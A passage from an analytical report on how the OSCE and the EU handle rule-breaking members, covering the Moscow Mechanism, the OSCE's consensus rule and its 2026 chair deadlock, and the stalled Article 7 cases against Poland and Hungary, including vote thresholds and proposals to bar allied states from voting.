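States that could not suspend Russia could still investigate it. The CSCE had agreed on a procedure for this in Moscow in October 1991, a few months before it adopted paragraph 16. This procedure, the Moscow Mechanism, allows a mission of independent experts to examine human rights violations, even if the state under scrutiny objects. That state can invite the mission or the Permanent Council can send one, but ten or more participating states together can also start the process without an invitation or a Council decision.

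An investigation can go ahead with the support of only ten of the 57 states. In the formula for a blocking coalition, *m* is 57 and *r* is 10, so it would take 57 − 10 + 1 = 48 states to block one. Russia and Belarus would fall far short of that, even with the support of every Central Asian state.

On 3 March 2022, a week after the invasion, 45 states invoked the Mechanism to examine the invasion's effects on human rights and civilians. The experts' report appeared on 13 April. According to Kolarz's summary, they found a pattern of violations of humanitarian law by Russian forces, and evidence of breaches of the right to life and of the ban on torture. The experts examined the conduct of both sides, but Russia refused to cooperate with them. The same 45 states ordered a follow-up in June. In July, 38 of these states began a separate investigation into alleged violations inside Russia, which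 the other seven did not join.

The 12 states that did not join the accusation in March included Russia, Belarus and the Central Asian republics. Their refusal shows how far the OSCE was from agreement among 56 states, although some of them might not have vetoed a suspension.

A Moscow Mechanism report can establish facts for governments, courts and journalists to use, but it cannot suspend a state, impose a penalty or make anyone follow its recommendations. Seventeen states used the Mechanism against Belarus after its rigged presidential election of 2020, and the government of Alexander Lukashenka ignored the resulting report. The Mechanism covers most of the finding stage of a compliance case, although the findings are those of the experts and not of the OSCE as a whole. The sanction stage still requires consensus, or consensus minus one.

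The Helsinki Commission argues that the Mechanism is not really an exception to consensus. States consented to such missions in advance when they accepted the document that created it, and every country that joined later accepted all existing commitments. After the 2022 investigation, Russia called the OSCE's human rights mechanisms "outdated and redundant for the most part". But it could not abolish them, because that also required consensus, the same rule that lets Russia block new decisions.

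This protection is limited because a state that leaves the OSCE could claim that its earlier consent has lapsed. Governments that value the Mechanism therefore have another reason to be wary of driving Russia out.

### Paying for work outside the common budget

The OSCE's secretariat can run some projects without the approval of all 57 states. Individual states fund these projects voluntarily through "extrabudgetary" contributions.

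Ukraine's supporters relied on this after Russia closed the field operations. The larger operation, a monitoring mission that had worked in Ukraine since 2014, still had close to 500 international monitors there when the invasion began. Its mandate expired at the end of March 2022. The secretariat proposed putting it into "hibernation" so it could restart quickly, but Russia refused. A small office in Kyiv, which helped with demining, environmental protection and elections, lost its mandate on 30 June. Some of its projects then continued under a donor-funded programme that the OSCE launched on 1 November. According to Crisis Group, the programme had 23 projects and needed €28.7 million in voluntary contributions up to July 2025.

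Poland used the same method for human rights meetings. Russia had blocked the OSCE's large annual human rights conference in 2021, so Poland created a replacement in Warsaw and asked other members to pay for it. Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* reports that 52 of the 57 states and almost 1,500 activists attended in 2023. At most four states other than Russia stayed away, so participation was much broader than in any Moscow Mechanism case against Russia.

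These arrangements replaced the OSCE's services better than its authority. Donors could pay for demining, but their money could not secure monitors' access to separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine, which had depended on an agreement with both Kyiv and Moscow. The OSCE's chair and secretariat may organize events without every state's consent, but Friesendorf and Wolff noted that texts adopted there do not count as OSCE documents. They also conceded that Russia could rightly say that donor-funded missions were no longer OSCE activities. The work also depends on donors' priorities and their willingness to keep paying.

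Members could use investigations and donations to work around a veto, but they still needed consensus to fill the posts that keep the OSCE running. Russia and Belarus vetoed Estonia's plan to chair the organization in 2024. Members settled on Malta, which is outside NATO, only a few days before their foreign ministers met in Skopje at the end of November 2023. At that meeting they extended the terms of the OSCE's senior officials only briefly, because they could not agree on a longer extension.

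### Approximate consensus

In 1994, not long after consensus minus one was introduced, the Parliamentary Assembly proposed loosening the general rule to "approximate consensus". Hand, Helwig and Schlager of the Helsinki Commission define this as the support of at least 90% of the participating states, which must also provide at least 90% of the organization's financial contributions. Paragraph 16 applies only to violations, but the proposal could also have covered budgets and appointments.

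A 90% threshold would require 52 of today's 57 states to agree, so six could block a decision. Russia and the five allies that Liechtenstein listed (Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan) would make exactly six. If the rule also excluded Russia from voting on its own case and from the total, 51 of the remaining 56 states would have to agree. Blocking a decision would still take six states, but Russia could not be one of them, so its five allies would be one short.

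That margin is thin. The 45 states that invoked the Moscow Mechanism are only 79% of the membership, so they could not have carried a decision alone under either version. Under the financial condition, states that together pay more than a tenth of the contributions could also block a decision, however few they were. This would most obviously protect the largest contributors from being outvoted by many small ones. Even so, Belarus could not have blocked a decision alone unless it paid more than a tenth of the contributions.

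The members never adopted the proposal. The basic difficulty, according to the Helsinki Commission, is that the consensus rule can only be changed by consensus. Any state that expects to need its veto can therefore block the change. The Commission also doubts that a partial reform would be safe. If members gave up consensus on some subjects but kept it for the budget or new commitments, an outvoted state could retaliate by blocking those.

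Yugoslavia's acceptance of paragraph 16 shows that such a change is possible, but after 1992 every government knew what the rule could lead to. According to Just Security, changing the consensus principle by consensus is now almost certainly impossible. States could have ignored Russia's objection and declared a new rule adopted, as the chair at Cancún did with Bolivia. Kuleba may have meant something like this when he demanded a "precedent". But it would have given Russia a much stronger legal complaint than Yugoslavia had.

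### The OSCE in late 2026

The budget dispute lasted five years. In *Consensus or Collapse?*, a policy brief for the Stimson Center, Kantaria (2026) describes how the OSCE was funded through "provisional twelfths", monthly payments of one twelfth of the previous year's budget. These kept staff in their jobs, but without an approved budget the OSCE could not start new projects and had difficulty planning. Members approved a budget in March 2026. Kantaria attributes the deadlock to a procedure that lets one state block the budget, and warns that another could occur because the procedure has not changed. Kantaria nevertheless advises against suspending members, and prefers more flexible procedures and more voluntary funding.

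The participating states agreed more easily on the next budget, for 2027, and the OSCE (2026) announced their consensus on 27 November. Russia could have blocked the budget but didn't, which suggests that it still wanted a functioning organization of some kind.

Two days later, Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyanskiy, described the limits of that interest. He told the news agency RIA Novosti that taking part would become pointless if the OSCE finally abandoned consensus and began to take away the Russian delegation's "right of voice", but added that it had not come to that. Lenta.ru's *Российский дипломат назвал главное условие работы Москвы в ОБСЕ* (2026) used a Russian phrase that normally means the right to vote, whereas RT's *Полянский* (2026) reported the condition as limits on Russia's ability to speak. The CSCE took both from Yugoslavia within two months in 1992, so Russia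 has reason to think that losing one would lead to losing the other. An ambassador has an obvious interest in making the consequences of exclusion sound serious, but the statement is consistent with the Russian foreign ministry's warning in March 2022 that its patience with the OSCE was "not unlimited".

Foreign ministers then met in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December, without their American and Russian counterparts. They had to choose a successor to Switzerland, whose year in the chair was about to end. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had offered to serve, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE : aucun accord sur la présidence 2027* (2026). Switzerland had proposed naming the chairs for the next three years together, presumably so that states could accept a chair they disliked in exchange for one they wanted. The Swiss government said on 19 November that a large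 majority of states supported this plan, but the meeting ended without consensus on it.

The ministers did agree on some other subjects, including the management of risks during conflicts, the security implications of new technologies and the prevention of torture, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). But the chair matters more to the organization's survival. Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026) quotes Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary who closed the meeting, as warning that if members missed the 31 December deadline and had no chair, there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings and no decisions. That would close the forum for dialogue that many governments had cited as their reason for keeping Russia in.

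Russia's part in this deadlock is unclear. Its delegation was hostile. Alexander Grushko, the deputy foreign minister who led it, said that the OSCE was losing its reason to exist and would eventually die unless the West abandoned confrontation. But *欧安组织轮值主席国难产 各方分歧难解* (Liu, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that some Western states questioned Azerbaijan's candidacy on human rights grounds. Suspending Russia would not have settled that disagreement, because under consensus Azerbaijan's critics could still block its candidacy and Azerbaijan could still block a rival's. *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that consultations would continue in Vienna the following week.

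## Why did the EU's Article 7 cases against Poland and Hungary stall?

The European Union is better equipped than the OSCE to judge its own members because it has binding treaties, a court, an elected parliament, and an exclusion rule that sets out who decides, by what majority and with what penalty. Yet it got no further with Poland and Hungary than the OSCE did with Russia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. The other governments never voted on either case.

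Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union provides for three decisions, only one of which requires unanimity. The usual explanation for the stall is that sanctions required that unanimous decision, and Poland and Hungary each promised to veto sanctions on the other. Nguyen (2025), in *What the EU should do about Viktor Orbán*, a paper for a Berlin research institute, attributed the stall in Hungary's case partly to the unanimity requirement and to Poland's support for Hungary until October 2023. But the unanimity requirement does not explain why the governments failed to take the first decision, which needed the support of only four fifths of them.

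### The three decisions

Article 7 covers breaches of the EU's founding values, which include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. It originated in the Treaty of Amsterdam, which came into force in 1999. *Reviving ‘the Dead Provision’* (Jankovský, 2024) reports that several diplomats who attended the negotiations recalled intending it as a deterrent. They had thought it highly unlikely that a member would ever behave badly enough for the others to use it.

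The first decision is a finding of a "clear risk of a serious breach". One third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission can propose it. The Council adopts it by a majority of four fifths of its members, after the Parliament consents. Before making the finding, the Council must hear the accused state and can send it recommendations by the same procedure. The finding carries no penalty. The Council of the EU's public guide, *Article 7 procedures*, describes this stage as preventive and the start of a dialogue.

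The second decision is a finding that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. The European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, decides this unanimously after inviting the accused state to submit observations. One third of the member states or the Commission can propose the finding. The Parliament must again consent to it but cannot propose it.

The third decision is the penalty. After a finding of serious and persistent breach, the Council can decide by qualified majority to suspend some of the state's membership rights, including its vote in the Council. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* mentions no separate proposal and does not require the Parliament's consent, but it obliges ministers to consider the effects on people and companies. The state's obligations continue, and the Council can later change or lift the suspension, again by qualified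 majority.

Punishing a breach therefore takes fewer votes than finding one, so the obvious point for an ally to intervene is the finding. A government that accepted the finding and hoped to soften the penalty would give up its veto, because it could not block a qualified majority on its own.

Article 7 does not require the first decision to come before the second. Jankovský treats them as independent mechanisms, so leaders could have gone straight to a finding of serious and persistent breach if the Commission or a third of the states had proposed one.

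### Counting the votes

Article 354 of the companion treaty, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, sets the voting rules. In the EUR-Lex text, the accused state's representative "shall not take part in the vote", and the state does not count towards the one-third or four-fifths thresholds.

The EU has 27 members, so 26 remain when one is accused. A third of 26 is 8.67, so nine states can make a proposal. Four fifths of 26 is 20.8, so the first decision needs 21 votes, and six states can block it. If the accused state still counted in the total, that decision would need 22 votes and five states could block it.

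Press figures for this four-fifths majority differ. European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) gives it as 21 of 27 states, but the correct total is 26 because the accused state is not counted. Before the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020, the correct figure was 22 votes, because there were 27 states besides the accused one. A chart by ECNL (2025), a centre for civil society law, correctly leaves the accused state out at each decision.

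For a suspension, Article 354 requires a stricter qualified majority than the Council usually applies. Under the rule, published by EUR-Lex, at least 72% of the participating states must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of those states' population. With 26 states taking part, at least 19 must vote in favour, so eight can block a suspension. A smaller group can also block it if it represents more than 35% of the population.

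| Decision | Votes needed from the other 26 states | Smallest blocking coalition | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | 21 | 6 | Same as a vote against |
| Serious and persistent breach | No vote against | 1 | None |
| Suspension of rights | 19, with 65% of the population | 8, or states with more than 35% of the population | Same as a vote against |

Article 354 provides that abstentions do not prevent the second decision, but makes no such provision for the other two. To block the second decision, an ally of the accused state therefore has to vote against the finding in its own name. At the first, six governments could block a finding by abstaining, without defending the accused state or even expressing an opinion about it.

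To make a proposal or give consent under Article 7, the Parliament needs two thirds of the votes cast, and those in favour must also be a majority of all members. Article 354 excludes only the accused state's representative in the Council and the European Council, so members of the Parliament elected in that state can still vote on the case.

### Hungary's promise to Poland

Hungary promised to protect Poland almost two years before the case against Poland began. Poland's Law and Justice party returned to power in October 2015 and quickly passed laws that critics considered a threat to the independence of the media and the constitutional court. On 8 January 2016 Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, told Hungarian public radio that sanctions would need unanimity and that "Hungary will never support any sort of sanctions against Poland". DW's *Hungary's Orban backs Poland against Brussels*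 (2016) noted that Poland might not need the help, since the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said the day before that a bid to limit Poland's voting rights was unlikely.

The Commission made its proposal on 20 December 2017, the first use of Article 7. It cited "systemic threats" to the independence of the Polish judiciary, according to Business Recorder's *Hungary's Orban slams EU action on Poland* (2017). A briefing published the next day, *EU integration could provide a way to sanction Hungary* (2017), warned that Hungary might be the next state accused and that the two governments could veto each other's sanctions.

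Orbán repeated the promise on 22 December, two days after the Commission had acted. According to the Hungarian government's official transcript, *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on Kossuth Radio’s “180 Minutes” programme* (2017), he said there was no point in launching a procedure because Hungary would be "an insurmountable obstacle blocking their path". Gergely (2017), in *Hungary on EU's Polish Sanctions*, translated the same remark as a promise to "form a road block they can't get around". Orbán was trying to persuade the other governments to give up before they voted.

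Orbán said he was acting in Hungary's interest as well as out of friendship. He called Poland the "flagship" of Central Europe and argued that without it, the region's governments would carry too little weight in the EU. He gave another reason in a Polish television interview. According to the Hungarian government's transcript, *Interview with Viktor Orbán on Polish public television TVP*, he said that "Poland can count on Hungary" and that what was happening to Poland "may be done to another country tomorrow". Hungary was an obvious candidate to be that country. The Hungarian government's *Hungary stands by Poland* (2018) dates the interview to the evening of 3 January.

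Having to object openly did not embarrass Orbán. When the radio interviewer asked whether Hungary would do better to keep quiet, since other governments thought it more reasonable than Poland, he replied that he did not crave their recognition. A public promise of a veto was also easy to make, because once everyone knew the second decision would fail, Hungary was unlikely ever to have to cast the veto.

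### Poland's promise to Hungary

On 12 September 2018 the Parliament proposed that the Council find a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values in Hungary. This was the first time the Parliament had used its right to make such a proposal, according to *European Parliament Triggers Article 7 against Hungary*, published by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. The Parliament's complaints included changes to the courts and the constitution, and threats to the media and to academic freedom.

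The result depended on excluding abstentions from the count. Members cast 448 votes in favour and 197 against, while 48 abstained. The votes in favour made up 69.5% of the 645 yes and no votes, above the required two thirds. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the share would have fallen to 64.6% and the proposal would have failed by 14 votes. Hungary asked the EU's highest court to annul the resolution, arguing that abstentions should have counted.

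The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary in June 2021. Its *Judgment in Case C-650/18 Hungary v Parliament* (2021) explains that a "vote cast" in ordinary language is a vote for or against something, whereas abstaining means refusing to take a position. The abstaining members had also known in advance that the Parliament would not count abstentions as votes cast. Abstentions still mattered to the second condition, which required a majority of all members to vote in favour, because they did not add to that total.

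Judges have only a limited role in these cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the accused state can challenge such a proposal, and only for breaking the procedural rules in Article 7. Hungary could ask the judges whether the Parliament had counted the votes correctly, but not whether Hungarian democracy was really at risk, which remained for the other governments to decide.

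On the day of the vote, Poland's foreign ministry said that Poland "will vote against any sanctions on Hungary", Rettman reported for EUobserver. The ministry argued that every country had a sovereign right to make the internal reforms it considered appropriate, according to DT Next's *Poland says it will block any EU sanctions against Hungary* (2018). The next day the foreign minister, Jacek Czaputowicz, told journalists in Vilnius that Poland would oppose the case in the Council, adding, "we will veto that decision if it comes to the sanctions". TVN24's *Polish FM* reported that he justified this as solidarity with a region under pressure from the EU.

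The two governments later confirmed the arrangement in person, when Czaputowicz and his Hungarian counterpart, Péter Szijjártó, talked before a meeting of EU foreign ministers in Luxembourg. Szijjártó said they had "mutually assured each other" of support. The Hungarian government's *Hungary will not vote through any sanctions against Poland* reports that both ministers considered the cases a punishment for refusing to admit migrants. It is undated but refers to proceedings against both countries, so the two ministers probably met after September 2018.

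These promises were enough to block only the second decision. To block the first, Hungary needed five governments besides Poland to vote against a finding or abstain.

### Hearings without a decision

The Council began to discuss Hungary in the autumn of 2018. Human Rights Watch (2018) urged ministers, who were due to take up the case on 16 October, to adopt a clear plan for declaring Hungary in serious breach of EU values. Ministers held hearings instead. Pardavi, in *Article 7 Alive But Needs Booster Shot*, counted six hearings by May 2024, which had produced no finding and no recommendations to the Hungarian government. Pardavi, who co-chairs the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, thought Hungary had by then moved well beyond a "clear risk" to a serious and persistent breach.

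The Parliament reached a similar view, saying in September 2022 that many of its original concerns had persisted or grown worse. In January 2024 it regretted the Council's failure to make progress and asked the Commission and the member states to start the procedure for the second decision, which the Parliament could not propose itself. Pardavi did not expect them to.

The hearings put little pressure on governments to take sides. Without full public records, a minister could attend every hearing and never reveal how the government would vote. Pardavi wanted the Council to publish full minutes and conclusions, so that the public could see which questions ministers asked and which subjects they avoided. She also wanted recommendations with deadlines, so that outsiders could check whether Hungary had complied.

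Hungary also held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2024, as Pardavi had said it would. Its ministers then chaired most Council meetings, including those on democracy and the rule of law. Article 354 removes an accused state's vote on its own case, but the state still holds the presidency when its turn comes, which gives it some influence over what the Council discusses and when.

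### The end of Poland's case

Law and Justice lost its majority in Poland's election of October 2023. In February 2024, the new government presented the Council with a plan for restoring the rule of law. In May, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that there was no longer a clear risk of a serious breach and that the Commission would withdraw its proposal. The case ended after almost six and a half years, and the Council never voted on it.

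Many ministers welcomed the Commission's decision, but some experts thought it premature. Pardavi quotes one of them, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Izdebski, who pointed out that Poland had not yet enacted any law to repair the damage. Bills on the Constitutional Tribunal and the body that nominates judges were still in parliament, and President Andrzej Duda could veto them. If Law and Justice returned to power, the tools it had created would still be in place. Izdebski also worried that the decision looked political and would give Orbán an easy argument.

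The Hungarian government made that argument. In a six-page letter to the Commission, its EU affairs minister, János Bóka, asked why promises of reform were now enough when Poland had not carried them out. Hungary, which had earlier promised to block any penalty against Poland, was now complaining that the EU was letting Poland off too easily. The two governments had been allies while both faced Article 7 cases, but the alliance ended after Poland's government changed.

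Izdebski's criticism is reasonable, because a risk does not disappear when a government announces a plan. But the case concerned a government's intentions as well as its laws, and the intentions had clearly changed. Keeping it open would also have given Polish reformers little reward for their efforts. In any case, the Commission had made the proposal and could withdraw it without asking the Council.

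### Slovakia as Hungary's new protector

Poland's change of government might have made sanctions on Hungary possible, but Robert Fico returned as prime minister of Slovakia in the same month as Poland's election. Nguyen described Fico as Orbán's new ally and cited this as a particular reason to doubt that the EU could suspend Hungary's voting rights.

Fico's government had much in common with Orbán's, including its attitude to Russia. In December 2025, Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic all obtained exemptions from a €90 billion EU loan package for Ukraine. Leaders never held a vote on a finding, so how Slovakia would have voted is unknown. A government that promises or hints at a veto may back down when 25 others are waiting for its answer, but leaders had no good reason to assume that Fico would, and a single vote against would have blocked the finding.

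Slovakia had not faced an Article 7 case. Its example shows that an accused state can find a protector that has not itself been accused, and can replace one that changes sides. Poland's departure made no practical difference to the second decision, although Poland had seemed indispensable to Hungary's defence for five years.

At the first decision, on whether there was a clear risk, Slovakia was only one of the six states needed to block a finding, as Poland had been. In May 2025, the Netherlands organized a declaration condemning new Hungarian measures against LGBT+ people, which gave an unusual indication of where the other states stood. Within a day, 20 states had signed it. Apart from Hungary, six states did not sign, the minimum that could have blocked a finding: Bulgaria, Croatia, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

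The declaration was not a vote, and the match may be partly a coincidence. European Pravda wrote that Poland and Romania might eventually support action against Hungary. Poland was a few days from the second round of a presidential election, and its government probably wanted to keep LGBT+ rights out of the campaign. But some signatories might have hesitated to support a formal finding. Still, the declaration suggests that by 2025 a four-fifths majority was close but not assured.

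### Why ministers never voted on the first decision

The veto promises are enough to explain why there was no second decision. Any proposal to find a serious and persistent breach would almost certainly have failed, so unsurprisingly neither the Commission nor nine member states made one. The promises are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a first decision, which neither Poland nor Slovakia could have blocked alone.

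Jankovský argued that the Council was obliged to put the question on its agenda and decide it, and that ministers kept postponing it because the treaty sets no time limit. The treaty gives ministers more freedom than Jankovský suggested, since it provides only that the Council "may" make a finding. They could leave the cases open for years without clearly breaking a rule, and no government had to vote against a finding to stop it.

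The cases may have stalled partly because ministers expected a veto of any later sanctions. When everyone knows that an ally will block sanctions, a finding of clear risk amounts to a reprimand, and a government may not think a reprimand is worth a quarrel with Budapest or Warsaw. Orbán encouraged this reasoning when he said there was no point in starting.

But the first decision had some value without the second. Ministers could have recorded a common judgment of Hungary's conduct and adopted recommendations against which to measure its progress. In March 2025, Nguyen called for the Council to take the first decision even though Fico might block the second, because it would signal that the other members were prepared to go further. The expected veto made the first decision less useful, but it does not explain why 21 governments could not agree to issue a warning.

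The cases may have stalled because there were never 21 votes. European Pravda reported in May 2025 that the votes were still lacking after almost seven years, and the list of signatures supports this. A chair who expects a motion to fail has good reason not to hold a vote, since a failed motion would be a victory for the accused state. It is difficult to say whether the votes were also lacking in earlier years, because governments did not have to declare their positions. The lack of a majority also needs explaining, because most of the governments whose votes were missing were not close allies of Orbán, and the evidence against Hungary was extensive.

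Governments' reluctance to judge another member is a large part of the explanation. European Pravda attributed some governments' hesitation to fear of a precedent that others could later use against them, and not necessarily to a wish to protect Orbán. In Kiorri's April 2026 Euronews article, *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks*, Nguyen observed that more than one state had always been at risk of losing its rights under Article 7. A government that expects trouble with its own courts or media has an interest in keeping the procedure unused, even if it dislikes the state currently accused. Jankovský emphasized that ministers did not want to damage their relations with another government.

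Hungary could also retaliate. Article 354 excluded it from voting on its own case, but it kept its veto over foreign policy, sanctions on Russia and the EU's long-term budget. Since 2022 it had repeatedly used or threatened that veto to block or delay aid to Ukraine. According to Kiorri, it tried to veto the 2025 loan package after agreeing not to. A government that wanted Hungary's cooperation on Ukraine had to consider that a formal reprimand might provoke another veto.

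This reluctance does not fully explain the stall. In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of EU funds for Hungary by a qualified majority, so most governments were willing to act against another member when the decision had a practical effect. Suspending money offered some prospect of reform, while a finding of clear risk would have caused a dispute with Hungary and led only to a second stage that an ally would block.

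The cases probably stalled for both reasons. Reluctance kept the number of willing governments below or near 21, and the expected veto gave those governments little reason to persuade the rest. Reluctance probably mattered more, because a government that wanted to issue a warning could have supported one whatever Poland or Slovakia intended to do later. This is a judgment about motives, since there is no recorded vote or full set of minutes to confirm it.

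A common reform proposal is to replace unanimity at the second decision with a four-fifths or qualified majority. But the EU already had a four-fifths rule at the first decision and did not use it, so Jankovský, who supports abolishing unanimity, doubted that a lower threshold would be enough. He preferred a version of the Parliament's plan, under which a qualified majority in the Council could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether a serious breach existed, with a limit of six months for each step. Governments would then only have to agree that the Court should decide the question. Disqualifying both accused states from each other's cases would have removed their vetoes, but it would not have made the remaining governments more willing to vote.

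### Hungary after Orbán

As in Poland, an election did more to change the case than the Article 7 procedure did. Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in 2026 and began to reform the institutions that the Parliament had criticized. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group in the Parliament that includes Magyar's party, soon called for an end to the proceedings. Its *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* declared that Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's core values and that the case concerned past violations.

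The Parliament had made the proposal against Hungary, so the Commission could not withdraw it as it had in Poland's case. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end Article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026) reported that MEPs were on course to end the case. They planned to visit Hungary in October to assess the new government's progress and expected to make a final decision in early 2027.

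By December the outcome was less certain. On 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that members of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats were demanding further democratic reforms from Magyar's government. The issue had also become caught up in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, when the political groups redistribute its senior posts. Euronews' Hungarian edition added in *A szocialisták megkaszthatják a 7. cikk szerinti eljárás lezárását* (2026) that several Green and liberal members agreed with the Socialists. Sources in the EPP blamed the Socialists' harder position on lobbying by Klára Dobrev, a left-wing Hungarian politician.

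The Socialists have a respectable argument, since they are asking for the completed reforms that critics wanted before the Commission closed Poland's case. The EPP also has an interest in defending a government from its own political family, and its opponents have an interest in denying it a success. These motives are hard to separate when both sides are also bargaining over posts.

The Socialists' influence depends partly on what majority the Parliament needs to withdraw a proposal, which the treaties leave unclear. Article 7 has no rule for withdrawal, but Article 354 requires two thirds of the votes cast when the Parliament acts "for the purposes of Article 7". If this also applies to a withdrawal, slightly more than a third of those voting could keep the case open. The EPP could assemble an ordinary majority much more easily.

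An open case also has a legal effect, even if the Council makes no finding. EU countries normally refuse to examine asylum applications from one another's citizens, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Parliament's resolution lifted this restriction for Hungarians until the Council decides on the resolution. The effect therefore continues under Magyar's government, although the case began under Orbán. The member states, which could not agree to warn Orbán, have no vote on whether the Parliament withdraws the case.

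## Can accused allies be barred from voting on each other's cases?

The EU's exclusion rule bars an accused state from voting only on its own case, so Hungary and Poland could promise to protect each other. Several legal scholars argued for joint exclusion, which would bar the two governments from voting on each other's cases if both faced Article 7 cases.

### The argument about Poland and Hungary

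Within days of Orbán's first promise in January 2016, Kim Lane Scheppele of Princeton University argued in *EU can still block Hungary's veto on Polish sanctions* (Politico, 2016) that the EU could get round his veto. She set out a method that October in *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), when Poland had a few days left to comply with a Commission recommendation about its Constitutional Court. Scheppele thought the Polish government was ignoring the deadline because it knew Hungary would block any penalty.

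Scheppele wanted the Commission to open cases against both Hungary and Poland at the first stage of Article 7, on a clear risk of a serious breach. Neither could block the other's case at that stage, because a finding needs only four fifths of the members. If leaders then had to decide unanimously whether there was a serious and persistent breach, she argued, neither country should vote on the other. Everyone accepted that a state could not veto sanctions against itself, and she thought the same logic applied to any other state facing Article 7 proceedings. Letting a government that the EU had already warned decide whether to punish another for the same thing would "make a mockery of European values".

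The EU lawyer Dimitry Kochenov reached a similar conclusion in *Busting the myths nuclear* (2017). He noted that nothing in Article 7 limits it to one state at a time, and called it "indispensable" to open cases against both states if they were likely to support each other. He blamed the Commission for giving Hungary a veto over any serious penalty against Poland by pursuing Poland alone in its preliminary talks.

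The principle behind this argument is *effet utile*, French for "useful effect". When the meaning of a legal text is in doubt, lawyers should choose the reading that allows it to work. Painot (2024) applied this principle to Poland and Hungary in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool*, a paper for the Prague think tank Europeum. Painot argued that if each could always save the other, Article 7 could never lead to a penalty against either, so neither country's vote should count in the other's case.

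Even if this reading is right, it solves only part of the problem. Painot acknowledged that it could not extend to other Council decisions, where both governments would keep their vetoes and could use them to bargain. In December 2023 the EU released blocked funds to Hungary shortly before an important vote on Ukraine that Orbán's government was holding up.

### Objections to this reading

Scheppele wrote that the treaty did not say that an accused state loses its vote, and that everyone merely assumed it. Manuel Müller pointed out in a comment under her article that Article 354 does say so. This considerably weakens the argument for barring accused allies from voting on each other's cases. An unwritten principle might well extend from one accused state to two, but Article 354 refers to "the Member State in question", in the singular, and does not mention other states with pending cases.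 Müller thought joint exclusion made sense given the purpose of Article 7 but was hard to base on its wording. Another commenter, Gábor Halmai, agreed that neither Article 7 nor Article 354 supports it.

Combining the cases might get round the wording. *Treaty changes for the better protection of EU values in the Member States* (Bárd, Kochenov and colleagues, 2024) mentions opening proceedings against several states "in one bundle" so that all of them lose their votes. If leaders took a single decision on Hungary and Poland, both would arguably be states in question. But the leaders would then have to judge two countries' courts, media and constitutions with one vote, and a weak case against one government could succeed because the case against the other was strong.

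The appeal to purpose also has problems. *Effet utile* helps to choose between plausible readings, and it is doubtful that the singular wording allows more than one. Article 7 has some effect even without joint exclusion, because leaders can still use it against a state that no other member would protect with a veto. Its drafters also had more than one purpose. Kochenov explained the unanimity requirement as a way of making it very difficult to police members' values too aggressively. And if a veto is invalid whenever it prevents a justified penalty, then Slovakia's would be as invalid as Poland's, although nobody had opened a case against Slovakia, and the argument becomes one against unanimity itself.

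Opening a case also proves nothing about the state concerned. Scheppele was inconsistent about when a state should lose its vote. In one passage she wrote that pending cases against both countries were enough, and in another that a state should lose its vote once it had "already been warned". Under the first test, Hungary and Poland would have lost their votes on each other's cases from September 2018, when both cases were open, until the Commission withdrew Poland's in May 2024. Under the second, they would never have lost them, because the Council made no finding against either.

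Under EU law, an accusation alone does have one consequence, which is to change how other members may treat asylum applications from the accused state's citizens. But this rule comes from a protocol, reprinted in *Hungary v Parliament* (2021), that expressly refers to the opening of the procedure. The treaties' drafters evidently knew how to give legal effect to an open case, and Article 354 has no equivalent wording.

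No court has ruled on joint exclusion, because leaders never reached the vote at which they could have tried it. If they had disregarded Poland's vote and found Hungary in breach, Hungary could have challenged the decision on procedural grounds within a month, and the Court of Justice would have had another month to rule. Kochenov thought the Court could enforce the voting rules in this way. The Court's approach in *Hungary v Parliament*, where Poland intervened on Hungary's side, weighs against joint exclusion. It gave the words "votes cast" in Article 354 their ordinary meaning, and the ordinary meaning of "the Member State in question" is one state.

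By 2024 Kochenov was among those asking for a treaty amendment. Bárd and colleagues proposed that a state under any kind of Article 7 procedure should automatically lose its vote in another state's case, and that a four-fifths majority should replace unanimity. They wanted the treaty to settle the matter "unequivocally", which suggests they did not think the existing text did. But every member state, including those the amendment is meant to restrain, must ratify it.

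### The 2025 proposal to suspend single votes

By 2025 Poland had stopped protecting Hungary, and scholars were more concerned with Hungary's vetoes over foreign policy, especially sanctions on Russia. That July, Lucia Serena Rossi, a law professor in Bologna and a judge at the Court of Justice until 2024, proposed a new reading of Article 7 in *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe* (Rossi, 2025). Rossi agreed with Jankovský that leaders could go straight to a finding of serious and persistent breach, and argued that the Council could then suspend Hungary's vote on particular decisions instead of all its voting rights.

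The treaty allows the Council to suspend "certain" rights, and Rossi saw no requirement that these relate to the breach. Leaders could find that Hungary had undermined its judges' independence, and the Council could respond by suspending Hungary's vote on sanctions against other countries. The Council could do this generally or just before a particular vote. Hungary could avoid the suspension by abstaining, which would let the others go ahead without binding Hungary. Rossi hoped that a milder penalty would make governments less reluctant to start the process.

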